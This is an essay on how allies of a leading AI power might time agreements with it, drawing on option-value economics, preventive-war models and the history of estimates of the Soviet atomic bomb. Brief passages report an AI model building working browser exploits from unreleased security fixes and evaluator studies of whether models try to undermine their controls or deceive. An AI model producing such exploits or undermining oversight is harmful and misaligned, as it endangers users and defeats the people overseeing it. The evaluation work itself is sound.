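In cybersecurity, even a short lag may be dangerous. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. But Epoch AI used its successor, GLM-5.3, to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An ally without frontier access would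 have to defend itself with models that its attackers could also download.

A steady lag of three months would not prove that the balance of power was steady either. The example of accelerating growth shows that the same lag can separate two nearly equal economies or two very unequal ones, so a government that watches only the lag could miss a power shift as it happens.

### The American share of computing power

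Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. That leaves about 18 per cent for every other country, including America's allies. Segal earlier put the US share of the performance of large chip clusters at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen.

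Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers computing power the real American advantage over China. Parrack estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has nine times as much computing power. Extra chips speed up research by a limited amount because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so an American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The number of AI workers a country can run grows more nearly in proportion to its computing power. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many.

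The same reasoning applies to allies. A Japanese company can download a model as good as last season's best, but that does not give it the data centres to run a hundred thousand copies. If AI labour becomes a large part of economic output, measurements of model quality will understate the shift in power between the United States and Japan, because most of Japan's loss of power would come from its shortage of chips rather than its lag in model quality.

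Even with a large share of the chips, the United States depends on its allies as long as making those chips takes allied machines and memory. Under that condition, American demand for chips increases the allies' leverage. The American share could also change quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing power added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, about half of all the capacity ever added is less than nine months old, so a few years of heavy buying by other countries could change the distribution considerably.

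To estimate the probability of a decisive lead, an ally has to combine these measurements with judgements about several further steps. Suppose that AI must advance far enough to transform the economy, that rivals must fail to copy or sabotage the leader's systems, and that the leader must then turn its advantage into independence from its suppliers. If each step has a two-thirds chance and the steps are unrelated, the chance of all three is about 0.30, so an official who finds every step likely could still think a decisive lead less likely than not. The combined chance is higher if success at one step makes the next more likely, as it may when AI helps to improve AI.

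### Option value

When a decision is hard to reverse and more information is on the way, being able to decide later has value, which economists call *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a society that can either develop a wild area or preserve it. The society can develop a preserved area later, but it cannot undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that even if the society does not mind taking risks, a slightly positive expected benefit is not enough to justify developing now, because development removes the chance to act on what people learn later.

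Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, identified a common mistake in which planners replace an uncertain quantity with its average and then proceed as if they knew it. Henry proved that this makes irreversible choices look better than they are, because it ignores the cases in which the planners would have learned something and changed their minds.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) illustrate the idea with a factory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. The factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price is equally likely to rise to $300 or fall to $100, and it will then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is worth $2,200 today, so its expected profit is $600. The firm should therefore build now under the usual rule of making any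 investment with a positive expected profit.

If the firm waits a year, it loses this year's $200, but it can see whether the price goes up and build only if it does. This plan has an expected profit of $773 in today's money. Building at once would also be profitable, but waiting is worth $173 more.

Whether uncertainty about the price favours waiting depends on how far the price could fall. If the high price were $400 instead of $300, building now and waiting would each be worth $500 more, because the firm would own a factory after a price rise either way. The advantage of waiting would still be $173. But if the low price were $150 instead of $100, a factory would be worth building even after the price fell. Building now would then earn $850 and waiting only $795, so the firm should build now.

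Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, called this the "bad news principle". The firm has a reason to delay only if later news could make it regret investing. In one of his examples, an economy imports oil and does not know whether a new cartel will last. Firms would regret buying energy-saving machines if the cartel collapsed and energy-hungry ones if it survived, so they may put off buying either until they know.

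For an ally considering an early settlement, the bad news would be that no decisive lead is coming. This would be welcome in almost every other way, but the ally would have made its concessions for nothing. The risk that the lead will be even larger than expected is frightening, but by Bernanke's principle it is no reason to wait.

### The threshold for settling

We can add this doubt to the invented example with p, the chance that a decisive lead comes at all. The early package of 100, the late package of 40, the cost of 15 and the 0.6 chance of a kept promise stay the same. If no decisive lead comes, the package is worth nothing to the ally, which can get by without special terms.

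An ally that settles now pays 15 whatever happens and can expect a benefit of 0.6 × 100 = 60 if the lead comes. Settling is therefore worth 60p − 15. An ally that waits pays nothing unless the lead comes, and it then accepts the late package, which is worth 9 after costs, as before. Waiting is therefore worth 9p. Settling is better when

60p − 15 > 9p, or p > 15/51 ≈ 0.29

This number depends on how much the ally loses from each possible mistake. It loses 36 (45 minus 9) if it waits when a lead is coming, and 15 if it settles when no lead is coming. Because the loss from waiting wrongly is more than twice as large, settling can be the better choice even if the ally thinks a decisive lead is less likely than not.

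If the ally had to choose between settling now and never settling, it would settle whenever p exceeded 0.25, because 60p would then exceed 15. The option to settle later raises this threshold to 0.29. At p = 0.27, for example, settling now is worth 1.2, but waiting is worth 2.4. Arrow and Fisher described this situation, in which an irreversible step is better than never taking it but is still premature.

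The dispute about dominance therefore matters to the decision, but the ally does not have to resolve it completely. A government that agrees with Coates might put p at 0.1, which makes settling worth −9 and waiting 0.9. A government that expects American superintelligence to overwhelm every rival might put p at 0.6, which makes settling worth 21 and waiting 5.4. Both can decide without knowing p precisely. The decision is difficult when p is near the threshold, but a wrong choice there loses little on average because the two options are worth almost the same.

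Doubts about the leader's promise raise the threshold much more than the option to wait does. If the chance that the leader keeps its promise is 0.3 instead of 0.6, settling now is worth 30p − 15. The late package is no longer worth accepting, so waiting is worth zero. The ally should settle now only if p is above 0.5.

### Partial leads and extreme ones

In the example so far, the leader gains either a decisive lead or none. It could also gain a partial lead that reduces the ally's leverage without ending it. Suppose a lead 30 per cent as large makes both packages worth 30 per cent as much, because the ally needs less protection from a smaller lead. The early package is then worth 30 and the late one 12.

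If the ally is certain that a lead of this size will come, settling now is worth 0.6 × 30 − 15 = 3. Settling late would be worth 0.6 × 12 − 15 = −7.8, so an ally that waits would refuse the late package and end up with zero. Suppose instead the ally faces a 30 per cent chance of a full lead and a 70 per cent chance of none. The average size of the lead is the same, and settling now is still worth 3, but waiting is now worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 rather than zero.

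| What the ally expects | Settling now | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|
| A lead of 30% size for certain | 3 | 0 |
| A 60% chance of a lead of half size | 3 | 0 |
| A 37.5% chance of a lead of 80% size | 3 | 1.6 |
| A 30% chance of a full lead | 3 | 2.7 |

The average is 30 per cent in every row, so a planner who made Henry's mistake would treat all four cases alike. Waiting becomes more valuable as the same average risk is concentrated in rarer and larger leads. In this example, a late settlement is worthwhile only if the lead exceeds 62.5 per cent of full size. An ally that expects a moderate lead therefore gains nothing from being able to settle late, while one that expects either a huge lead or none gains almost as much from waiting as from settling.

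This gives some support to governments that distrust dramatic forecasts. If American superintelligence could transform the world, but AI could also spread like earlier technologies, governments have much to learn before they commit. A slow and fairly predictable loss of leverage sounds less alarming, but it leaves them less to learn and so gives them less reason to wait.

### News that worsens the terms

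The comparison with an investor fails in one important respect, because an ally that waits cannot count on getting the same terms later. Dixit and Pindyck's firm can wait because the factory still costs $1,600 after the price of widgets has gone up. An investor who holds a share option is protected in the same way, since the contract fixes the purchase price in advance. An ally has no such contract. It will want to settle when it learns that the leader will soon be far more powerful, but a more powerful leader will offer less.

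In the factory example, this can easily reverse the conclusion. Suppose the builder also hears about the higher widget price and raises the price of the factory from $1,600 to $3,000. Waiting then has an expected profit of only $136, compared with $600 from building at once, even though the uncertainty about widget prices is the same as before. Building at once is the better choice whenever the builder would raise the price above $1,980.

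In the ally's case, the threshold depends heavily on how far the terms fall:

| Value of the late package | Chance of a decisive lead above which the ally should settle now |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | never below certainty |
| 70 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.29 |
| 25 or less | 0.25 |

If the late package is worth 100, the ally, like an ordinary investor, loses nothing by waiting for the news, so it should wait unless it is already certain. If the late package is worth 25 or less, the right to settle later has no value, and the ally should decide as if this were its only chance. Bernanke's principle also needs a correction. Good news about widgets does not affect the firm's choice between building and waiting, but news that a decisive lead is coming counts against having waited, because the ally then has to accept a worse package.

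An ally therefore needs information before it loses its leverage. Suppose the leader still offered the early terms when the ally learned for certain that a lead was coming. The ally would then settle only when it needed to, and waiting would be worth 45p. At p = 0.35, this is 15.75, compared with 6 for settling now and 3.15 for waiting until the terms have worsened.

Physical bottlenecks may give allies some of this time. A laboratory might show that its system can design better chip-making machines well before anyone has built a factory to produce them, and the United States would still need the Dutch machines until the factory was running. A government with skilled testers of its own could notice such a capability early. However, American officials would probably know first, and might start to discount the value of Dutch machines before the substitutes existed. The Dutch could threaten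 to withhold deliveries in the meantime, but Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once before its partners look for other suppliers.

If the ally has a 50% chance of learning the truth before its terms worsen, waiting is worth 27p, the average of 45p and 9p. The threshold for settling now then rises from 0.29 to 0.45.

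## Uncertainty about when the lead will come

An ally may be sure that a decisive lead is coming and still not know whether it will take two years or twenty. If it knew the date, it could keep its freedom until the last safe year and then settle, but since it does not, it has to decide every year whether to settle or risk waiting another year. That decision depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance that the lead arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet.

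If the hazard rate is 5 per cent every year, the average wait is 20 years, and the lead has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within the first ten. If it has not arrived by then, the chance for the eleventh year is still 5 per cent. In other cases, the rate rises the longer the lead takes to arrive. If officials are sure that the lead will come within the next 20 years and think each year equally likely, the chance for the first year is one in twenty. If it has not come after ten years, only ten possible years remain, so the chance for the next one is one in ten.

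Forecasters more often give the chance of an event within a longer period. An even chance within ten years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 7 per cent a year. The rate is about 13 per cent for an even chance within five years and a little over 3 per cent for one within twenty.

### A weapon that arrives by chance

In Fearon's and Powell's models, both states know when power will shift. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) treats the date as random. One of its examples is the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes on the northern coast began to get muskets from European ships. Nobody could predict where the next ship would land, but the northern tribes expected their neighbours to have muskets before long. They attacked the tribes that had none, and the fighting lasted almost 30 years. By some estimates, the wars reduced the Maori population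 by more than a quarter.

In the model, two states divide one unit of benefits each year. At first, only state A has a new weapon. Each year state B acquires it with probability λ, which neither state can change. A's chance of winning a war is p₁₀ while only A has the weapon and p₁₁ once both have it. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, but fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB in every later year.

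Once B has the weapon, no further shift can occur, and the states agree on a division that reflects B's new strength. B cannot convincingly promise to ask for less. The most it can do to prevent an attack is to let A have everything until the weapon arrives. Bas and Coe's Proposition 2 gives the condition under which even this is too little, so that A attacks at once:

p₁₀ − cA + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(p₁₀ − p₁₁) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]λ(cA + cB)

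Suppose p₁₀ is 0.9, p₁₁ is 0.5, each state's cost is 0.05 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. A can expect 0.85 a year from fighting, which is worth 17 in today's terms. If it keeps the peace, it can have 1 a year until B gets the weapon. After that it can still hold on to 0.55 a year, because B would expect only 0.45 from a war. The condition becomes

0.85 + 7.6λ > 1 + 1.9λ, or λ > 0.15/5.7 ≈ 0.026

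A therefore attacks if B's yearly chance of success is more than about 2.6 per cent, even though B would then need 38 years on average. The threshold is this low because A is patient and would lose its advantage for good. With δ at 0.9 it would be about 5.6 per cent. The threshold also depends on how much power the weapon would shift:

| A's chance of winning once both have the weapon (p₁₁) | Yearly chance above which A attacks | Average wait at that chance |
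|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 38 years |
| 0.6 | 3.9% | 25 years |
| 0.7 | 7.9% | 13 years |
| 0.75 | 15.8% | 6 years |
| 0.8 or more | never | – |

In the last row, the shift in power is no larger than the combined cost of war, so A would not attack even if B were certain to have the weapon next year. Even a very large shift does not guarantee war, because A will tolerate the danger if it seems remote enough. A acts on its expectations, which may be wrong, so it may fight to prevent a shift that would never have come or do nothing shortly before one that does.

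An ally is in a slightly different position from state A, because neither it nor the leader has the decisive technology yet. Bas and Coe also consider this case, in which the danger depends on which side is more likely to get the technology first. If both have the same chance and would gain equally, the expected shift is zero. But if the rival has a 10 per cent chance of getting it next year, the state itself has a 1 per cent chance, and being the only one to have it is worth 40 percentage points in a war, the state expects to lose about 3.6 points in the coming year. Japan and Canada have almost no chance of building superintelligence before the United States does, so their own chances offset almost none of their expected loss.

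Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967, which broke out before either Israel or Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon. Israel's programme was far ahead, so Egypt had a reason to strike first, and on one account, which historians dispute, Israel attacked because it feared such a strike. Both countries had already seen what nuclear weapons did for other states. Bas and Coe argue that when nobody has seen a new technology in use, states will assume that its effects are modest, as they are for most technologies, and will see little reason to act. Many governments probably think about AI this way. It is a sensible starting point, but it leaves them slow to react if AI's effects turn out to be large.

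### Truman and the Soviet bomb

If the hazard rate is constant, a state that has no reason to attack this year will have none next year. Bas and Coe then let the rate rise for some years before it levels off, as it might while a weapons programme makes progress. As long as the shift is larger than the combined cost of war, the case for attacking grows stronger every year until the rate stops rising. State A may therefore do best to put off the costs of war while the chance is low and attack only when B seems close. By waiting, it risks B succeeding before it attacks.

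Bas and Coe think this may have happened to the United States. In June 1946, President Truman wrote a note to himself that began "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Senior American officials seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. They never did, and the Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949.

Historians have usually explained this restraint by the difficulty of an attack. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs and knew too little about Soviet facilities to destroy them in a limited strike. Others stress that an unprovoked attack on millions of civilians would have violated American ideals. Bas and Coe add that American leaders thought they had years before the Soviets would get the bomb. After the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War, the United States built up its forces in only two years,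 and it could have done the same from 1946 to 1948 if it had thought the matter urgent.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, judges that three years of analysis made the agency's projection of the first Soviet bomb more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, they doubted that it could come before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave Truman mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated this projection five days before the first Soviet test. Burr (2009) found that they repeated it again three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

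The estimates show what American officials expected, but they cannot show that Truman would have attacked if he had known the true date. Bas and Coe accept that their model can't settle this. A government would have neglected its preparations for war whether it thought the losses from war would be too great or believed it could wait.

The experience did little to improve the next forecast. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon, in August 1953, also came as a shock. The Soviet test came only nine months after the first American one.

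### A yearly rule for the ally

An ally also has a reason to put off the burdens of an agreement while the danger is remote. In the invented example, the ally loses 15 points whenever it settles, and settling late loses it 36 because the late package is worse. Suppose an early agreement also loses it 3 points for each year before the lead arrives. The ally might have to keep Chinese equipment out of its networks during those years, before it needs anything it gets in return.

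If the ally puts off settling for a year, it saves 3 points. It also risks losing 36 if the lead comes during that year. With a hazard rate of λ, delay pays as long as

36λ < 3, or λ < 1/12 ≈ 8.3%

The original loss of 15 points again does not affect the comparison. If the lead has a constant one-in-twelve chance of arriving each year, the average wait is twelve years. Twelve years at 3 points each come to 36 points, exactly what the ally would lose by settling late. An ally that expects this rate, which gives the lead an even chance of arriving within eight years, therefore has no clear reason to prefer either course. Here, the lead arrives when the ally's terms get worse, which may be before or after the breakthrough itself.

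An ally that trusts the leader less should wait longer. If the leader keeps its promise with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, the early agreement is worth 15 points and the ally would refuse the late one. The ally then loses only 15 points if it waits too long, so waiting is better until the yearly chance of the lead arriving reaches 20 per cent. A less burdensome agreement has the opposite effect. If the burden is 1 point a year and trust is at its original level, the ally should settle once the yearly chance is above about 2.8 per cent.

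Under the rule, an ally considers only one year at a time. This is enough if the hazard rate is steady or rising, but it can mislead the ally if the rate is likely to fall. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent this year, because one laboratory is about to try something new, and 1 per cent a year after that if the attempt fails. The rule favours settling now, but if the attempt failed, the ally would go on giving up 3 points a year for a century on average, unless it could leave the agreement.

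When the yearly chance of the lead coming rises over time, an ally can follow the rule correctly and still find that the lead comes before it settles. Officials who think the lead is equally likely to come in each of the next 20 years should wait eight years and then settle, because the yearly chance reaches one in twelve in the ninth year. There is a 40 per cent chance that the lead comes before then. Even so, they lose 26.1 points on average with this plan, compared with 31.5 if they settle immediately and 36 if they wait until the lead is there. Critics will find it hard to tell whether an ally that missed its chance in this way was unlucky or negligent.

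Bas and Coe have studied a related setting, deals that stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons. They found that a deal made when the state's programme seems close to success has to be more generous to that state than an early one. A state that expects the more generous offer will refuse the early one and continue its programme. A leading AI power might likewise turn down an ally's early proposal if it expects the ally to come back later and ask for less.

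### Why a rising state hides its progress

The officials in the 20-year example know only how much time has passed. If they could follow the leader's progress perfectly, they would settle at the start of the year in which the lead was due. They would give up 3 points and never settle too late. This information would therefore be worth about 23 points to them, more than the 15 they give up for the agreement.

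Bas and Coe use the same comparison to explain secrecy. If state A can see every step of B's weapons programme, it will know when B is about to succeed, which is when A has the strongest reason to attack. If A sees nothing, it has to spread its guesses over many years, so the chance it assigns to any single year stays low. A may then never feel an urgent need to act, which gives B more time in which it might succeed.

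To hide its bomb programme, the Soviet government put the facilities deep inside the country under the interior ministry and stopped scientists from publishing on the subject. According to Burr, it wanted to keep even the successful test secret, so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own weapons programme. Bas and Coe add that the Soviets delayed the test until they had enough material for more bombs, because they knew they would be vulnerable between testing one weapon and having several ready for use. The best time for the United States to act had passed before it had proof.

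An American AI company hides its methods mainly from competitors and thieves, since it has no reason to fear an attack from Japan. But the United States might also prefer that allied suppliers not know how soon it could replace their products, because a supplier that expects to lose its market in two years may charge more in the meantime or refuse to expand its factories.

AI companies and governments also have reasons to exaggerate how close the lead is. Companies want to impress investors, and a government that wants allies to sign quickly benefits if they think the lead is close. An ally should give little weight to American statements about the date, whether reassuring or alarming, if it cannot check them. Bas and Coe make this point about weapons programmes, where a state would always say that its progress was slow. But if inspectors can check the facts, a state whose progress really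 is slow may reveal this to prevent an attack.

### Acting against threats that do not exist

Secrecy can also lead a state to act too soon. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons, and rarely from economic growth alone. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, explains why it matters so much whether rivals can see these investments. A weapons programme takes years to produce anything, so a stronger rival that can watch it from the beginning can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and the programme is not worth starting. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect peace when states can observe each other's investments perfectly.

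If states can hide their investments, some will be tempted to arm in secret and present the others with a finished weapon. Their rivals know this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, and some of the states they attack will not have been arming. Debs and Monteiro's example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop a nuclear weapons programme that did not exist. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against a country that is not arming.

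A commenter on Kocher's article quotes David Lake, who asks where the uncertainty was, given that everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons. If Lake is right, false certainty caused the war and the theory fits the case badly. An ally could make either mistake about AI, settling because it cannot rule out a secret breakthrough or because its officials have persuaded one another that one has already happened.

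An ally that makes such a mistake ends up with an agreement it did not need, which is far less terrible than an unnecessary war. The better settling protects the ally, the more often it will make this mistake. In the example with an uncertain lead, the ally should settle if the chance of a lead is above 0.29. If the leader kept its promises with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, the threshold would fall to 0.22. An ally that put the chance at 0.25 would then be right to settle, even though no lead would come three times out of four.

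Debs and Monteiro's hopeful result about transparency does not apply to allies. Even if Japan could see every American data centre and every line of code, it could not deter the United States from pursuing a decisive lead. Full information would help Japan choose when to settle, but it would not prevent the shift in power.

### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

Companies use their most capable AI systems internally before anyone else can test them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may appear earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Similarly, an ally that tests only public models may never have seen the model that first weakens its bargaining position.

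Knowing how much of their own research the companies have handed over to AI would help, since a sudden increase could be an early sign of a fast takeoff. Companies have begun to report on this, and outsiders have begun to check their reports. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated research in its risk report for February. Outsiders who waited for METR's opinion got it about three months after the period it concerned.

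Later in the year METR could work much faster and from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October the company began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic explained that it could not make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions.

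METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, so this time the delay was only about a month. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also reported that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations and had left both its researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

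For an official in Seoul or Ottawa, a redacted outside review is much better than a company's word, but it is hard to turn into a hazard rate. It gives a competent outsider's conclusions about risk without most of the evidence needed to estimate when American AI might make Korean memory chips replaceable. The official can infer little from the redactions, because a company hiding a breakthrough would remove many of the same details as one protecting ordinary trade secrets.

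Evaluators at OpenAI have narrower access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but is glad it exists and thinks well of the organisations chosen.

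The two studies by evaluators at OpenAI were also not designed to measure how fast the United States is pulling ahead. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both studies could affect an ally's estimate of whether the leader will keep control of its AI and so be able to honour an agreement.

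Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers in other governments might take an evaluator's silence about a danger to mean that it had looked and found nothing.

### Signals an ally could act on

The best early evidence of the Soviet bomb came from a chemical plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946, an engineer from the plant reported that it was making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury explains that so much calcium of this purity could only be for a nuclear programme, which would use it to extract uranium metal from ore. American analysts calculated that the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

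The analysts did not believe the result, because geological surveys from before the war implied that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a programme of that size. In June 1947 they put the "absolute lower limit" for the date of a Soviet bomb at January 1950. But the Soviet Union had found usable deposits in the Urals, and it tested its bomb four months before that date.

Allied governments are better placed than the CIA was, because companies in their own countries supply the equivalent of the calcium. The Dutch and South Korean governments can ask their exporters what American customers have ordered, and for which years. If a large customer stopped placing long-term orders, or began to test an American substitute for a Japanese material, the supplier would probably notice well before the substitute was in mass production. Such changes are the most useful signal for an ally, because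 they bear directly on its leverage and could come years before the terms get worse. Rising orders are harder to interpret, because they show that the United States needs its suppliers today, but it may need them to build the systems that will replace them.

Large data centres and the power stations that supply them are difficult to hide and take a long time to build, so an ally can estimate American computing capacity some way ahead. CIA analysts used a similar method when they studied Soviet industrial capacity and the size of Soviet facilities, but they went wrong because they were too confident about one scarce resource. An ally could repeat the mistake by assuming that AI progress depends only on the number of chips. A better training method could make existing data centres far more productive without any visible change.

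Scientific publications can reveal what a country is working on. Time magazine reported on a RAND study that traced early Soviet atomic research mostly through Russian scientific periodicals and found that the work had begun during the war. But the study reconstructed this history after the Soviets had tested a bomb, and the CIA's analysts had found that Soviet security made it impossible to rely on open sources at the time. AI companies still publish some useful figures. Mowshowitz, for example, welcomed OpenAI's release of data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. An ally could follow such figures from year to year, and if a company stopped publishing them, the ally would have to decide what that meant.

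The clearest signals tend to come last. The Americans detected the first Soviet nuclear test when a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949 picked up radioactive particles on its filters. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the detection system's previous 111 alerts. Scientists confirmed the result within three weeks, but the American monopoly had already ended. A public release of a model that could design chip-making machines would also be convincing, but it might come too late to help a Dutch negotiator.

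If the ally has an even chance of a reliable warning while the early terms are still on offer, the risk of waiting another year roughly halves. The yearly chance of a lead at which the ally should settle then rises from about 8 per cent to about 17 per cent. But this helps only if the ally correctly judges how good its intelligence is. If it counts on warnings that never come, it may wait through a year with a 15 per cent chance of a lead, saving 3 points but risking an average loss of 5.4. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), a later study of states that watch a rival's programme and wait, finds that better monitoring can encourage the spread of nuclear weapons that it is meant to prevent.

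A warning is also useless if it comes six months before the shift and an agreement takes a year to negotiate. An ally can shorten the negotiation by working out its terms in advance. It can also decide beforehand which observations would make it settle, so that its officials do not explain away the next warning sign. Preparing a draft requires the ally to give up little compared with signing one, and it can leave the draft unsigned for as long as the yearly chance of a shift stays low.

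## How the leader's own uncertainty affects the terms on offer

A draft agreement is useful to an ally only if the leader will sign it. In the invented example, the leader gives an ally a package worth 100 for settling early and 40 for settling late. A leader that is certain of gaining a decisive lead can save 60 by waiting, so it will settle early only if the ally offers a great deal in return. The leader has more reason to sign early if it is unsure of gaining that lead.

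### What a leader gains by signing

Forethought argues that the United States will need its allies to beat China, and that the allies should make their help conditional on access to frontier AI. The value of that help depends on how close the race is. Suppose the leader would gain 400 points by winning, and one ally's equipment and diplomatic support would raise its chance of winning from 55 to 60 per cent. The support would then be worth 20 points. If it instead raised the chance from 95 to 96 per cent, it would be worth only 4. Overconfident American officials would therefore offer too little for allied help, even if they did not want to treat allies badly.

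John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, reasoned like a confident leader in June 1955. He thought the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) concludes that Dulles knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviets to back down first. Dulles was dealing with an enemy, but an American official who expects AI to make allied suppliers unnecessary could reason the same way about them.

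Even a confident leader would give up little by making some promises. Forethought points out that the United States could promise never to attack its allies and still become as rich as it liked, since conquering them is not an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and have less reason to attack American data centres. But Forethought also recognises that Washington might refuse to make such a promise binding, because that could mean permanently handing military and political power to AI systems that no later government could overrule. Patell and Guest are also interested in how a leader could reassure other states.

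American companies may be more eager than their government to sign a deal. Allied customers bring them revenue, and Forethought thinks data centres abroad would strengthen the companies' position in disputes with Washington. The government may want things that have nothing to do with AI. Lawfare notes that the Trump administration has already linked access to American AI to unrelated trade demands.

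### The veil of uncertainty

People often agree more easily on rules when they don't know whom the rules will favour. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this lack of knowledge the "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Two farmers who share a river might agree in spring to divide the water equally if there is a drought, because neither knows whose well will run dry. By August, one of them knows his well is full and would refuse the same deal.

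The term "veil of uncertainty" recalls the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but can't predict how an agreement will affect them. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, used the idea to help explain why states set up common institutions for some cross-border problems and not others. Negotiators who don't know where they will end up have a reason to look for terms they could accept in any position.

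Suppose two states do not know which will need the other more in ten years, and they consider a rule that the stronger must help the weaker. Helping takes 25 points from the stronger state and gives 50 to the weaker, because access to an existing AI model, for example, can be worth far more to the user than the owner gives up by providing it. If each state has an even chance of being the stronger, each expects to give 12.5 points and receive 25, so both should sign.

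A favourite with a 90 per cent chance of ending up stronger expects to give 22.5 points and receive only 5, so it would sign only if the other state added at least 17.5 points in some other form. Under this rule alone, the favourite gains from signing only if its chance of ending up stronger is below two-thirds.

The probability that the United States will have better AI than Canada is far above two-thirds. The United States is much less certain to beat China, but that uncertainty does not create a veil of ignorance between the United States and Canada. If China won, Canada could do little to compensate the United States. Canadian help is useful mainly because it makes an American defeat less likely, so the United States would want it before the race is over.

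The United States' future need for allied industry is less certain. If AI soon designs good substitutes for Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials, the allies will be the ones who need help. If progress slows, or if most of the value lies in robots and factories, American companies may depend on allied suppliers for decades and have to pay whatever those suppliers ask. Brookings considers physical and industrial AI the most realistic opening for middle powers. An agreement that neither side will cut the other off could therefore protect the United States too, as long as American officials think there is a real chance they will need the protection.

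Officials may be too sure of themselves to see this. Two evenly matched states that each put their own chance of being stronger at 75 per cent would both refuse the rule in the example, although both would gain from it on average. Schub's *Are You Certain?*, a study of decisions about war, argues that leaders and their advisers often overstate how precise their information is. This happens most when the people who run a state's diplomacy have no part in making the estimates, or when its leaders have no combat experience. If the same is true of AI, a government should be wary of forecasts that its technical or intelligence staff prepare without its diplomats.

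### How different forecasts affect the price

A leader that promises to help an ally after gaining a decisive lead has to deliver only if it gains that lead. The more likely the leader thinks this is, the more it will ask for in return. How much the ally is willing to offer depends on its own estimate, which may be much lower.

In the invented example, if the lead comes, an early settlement is worth 51 points more to the ally than waiting, before subtracting what the ally gives up for it. The ally should therefore give up at most 51 points multiplied by its own estimate of the chance of a lead.

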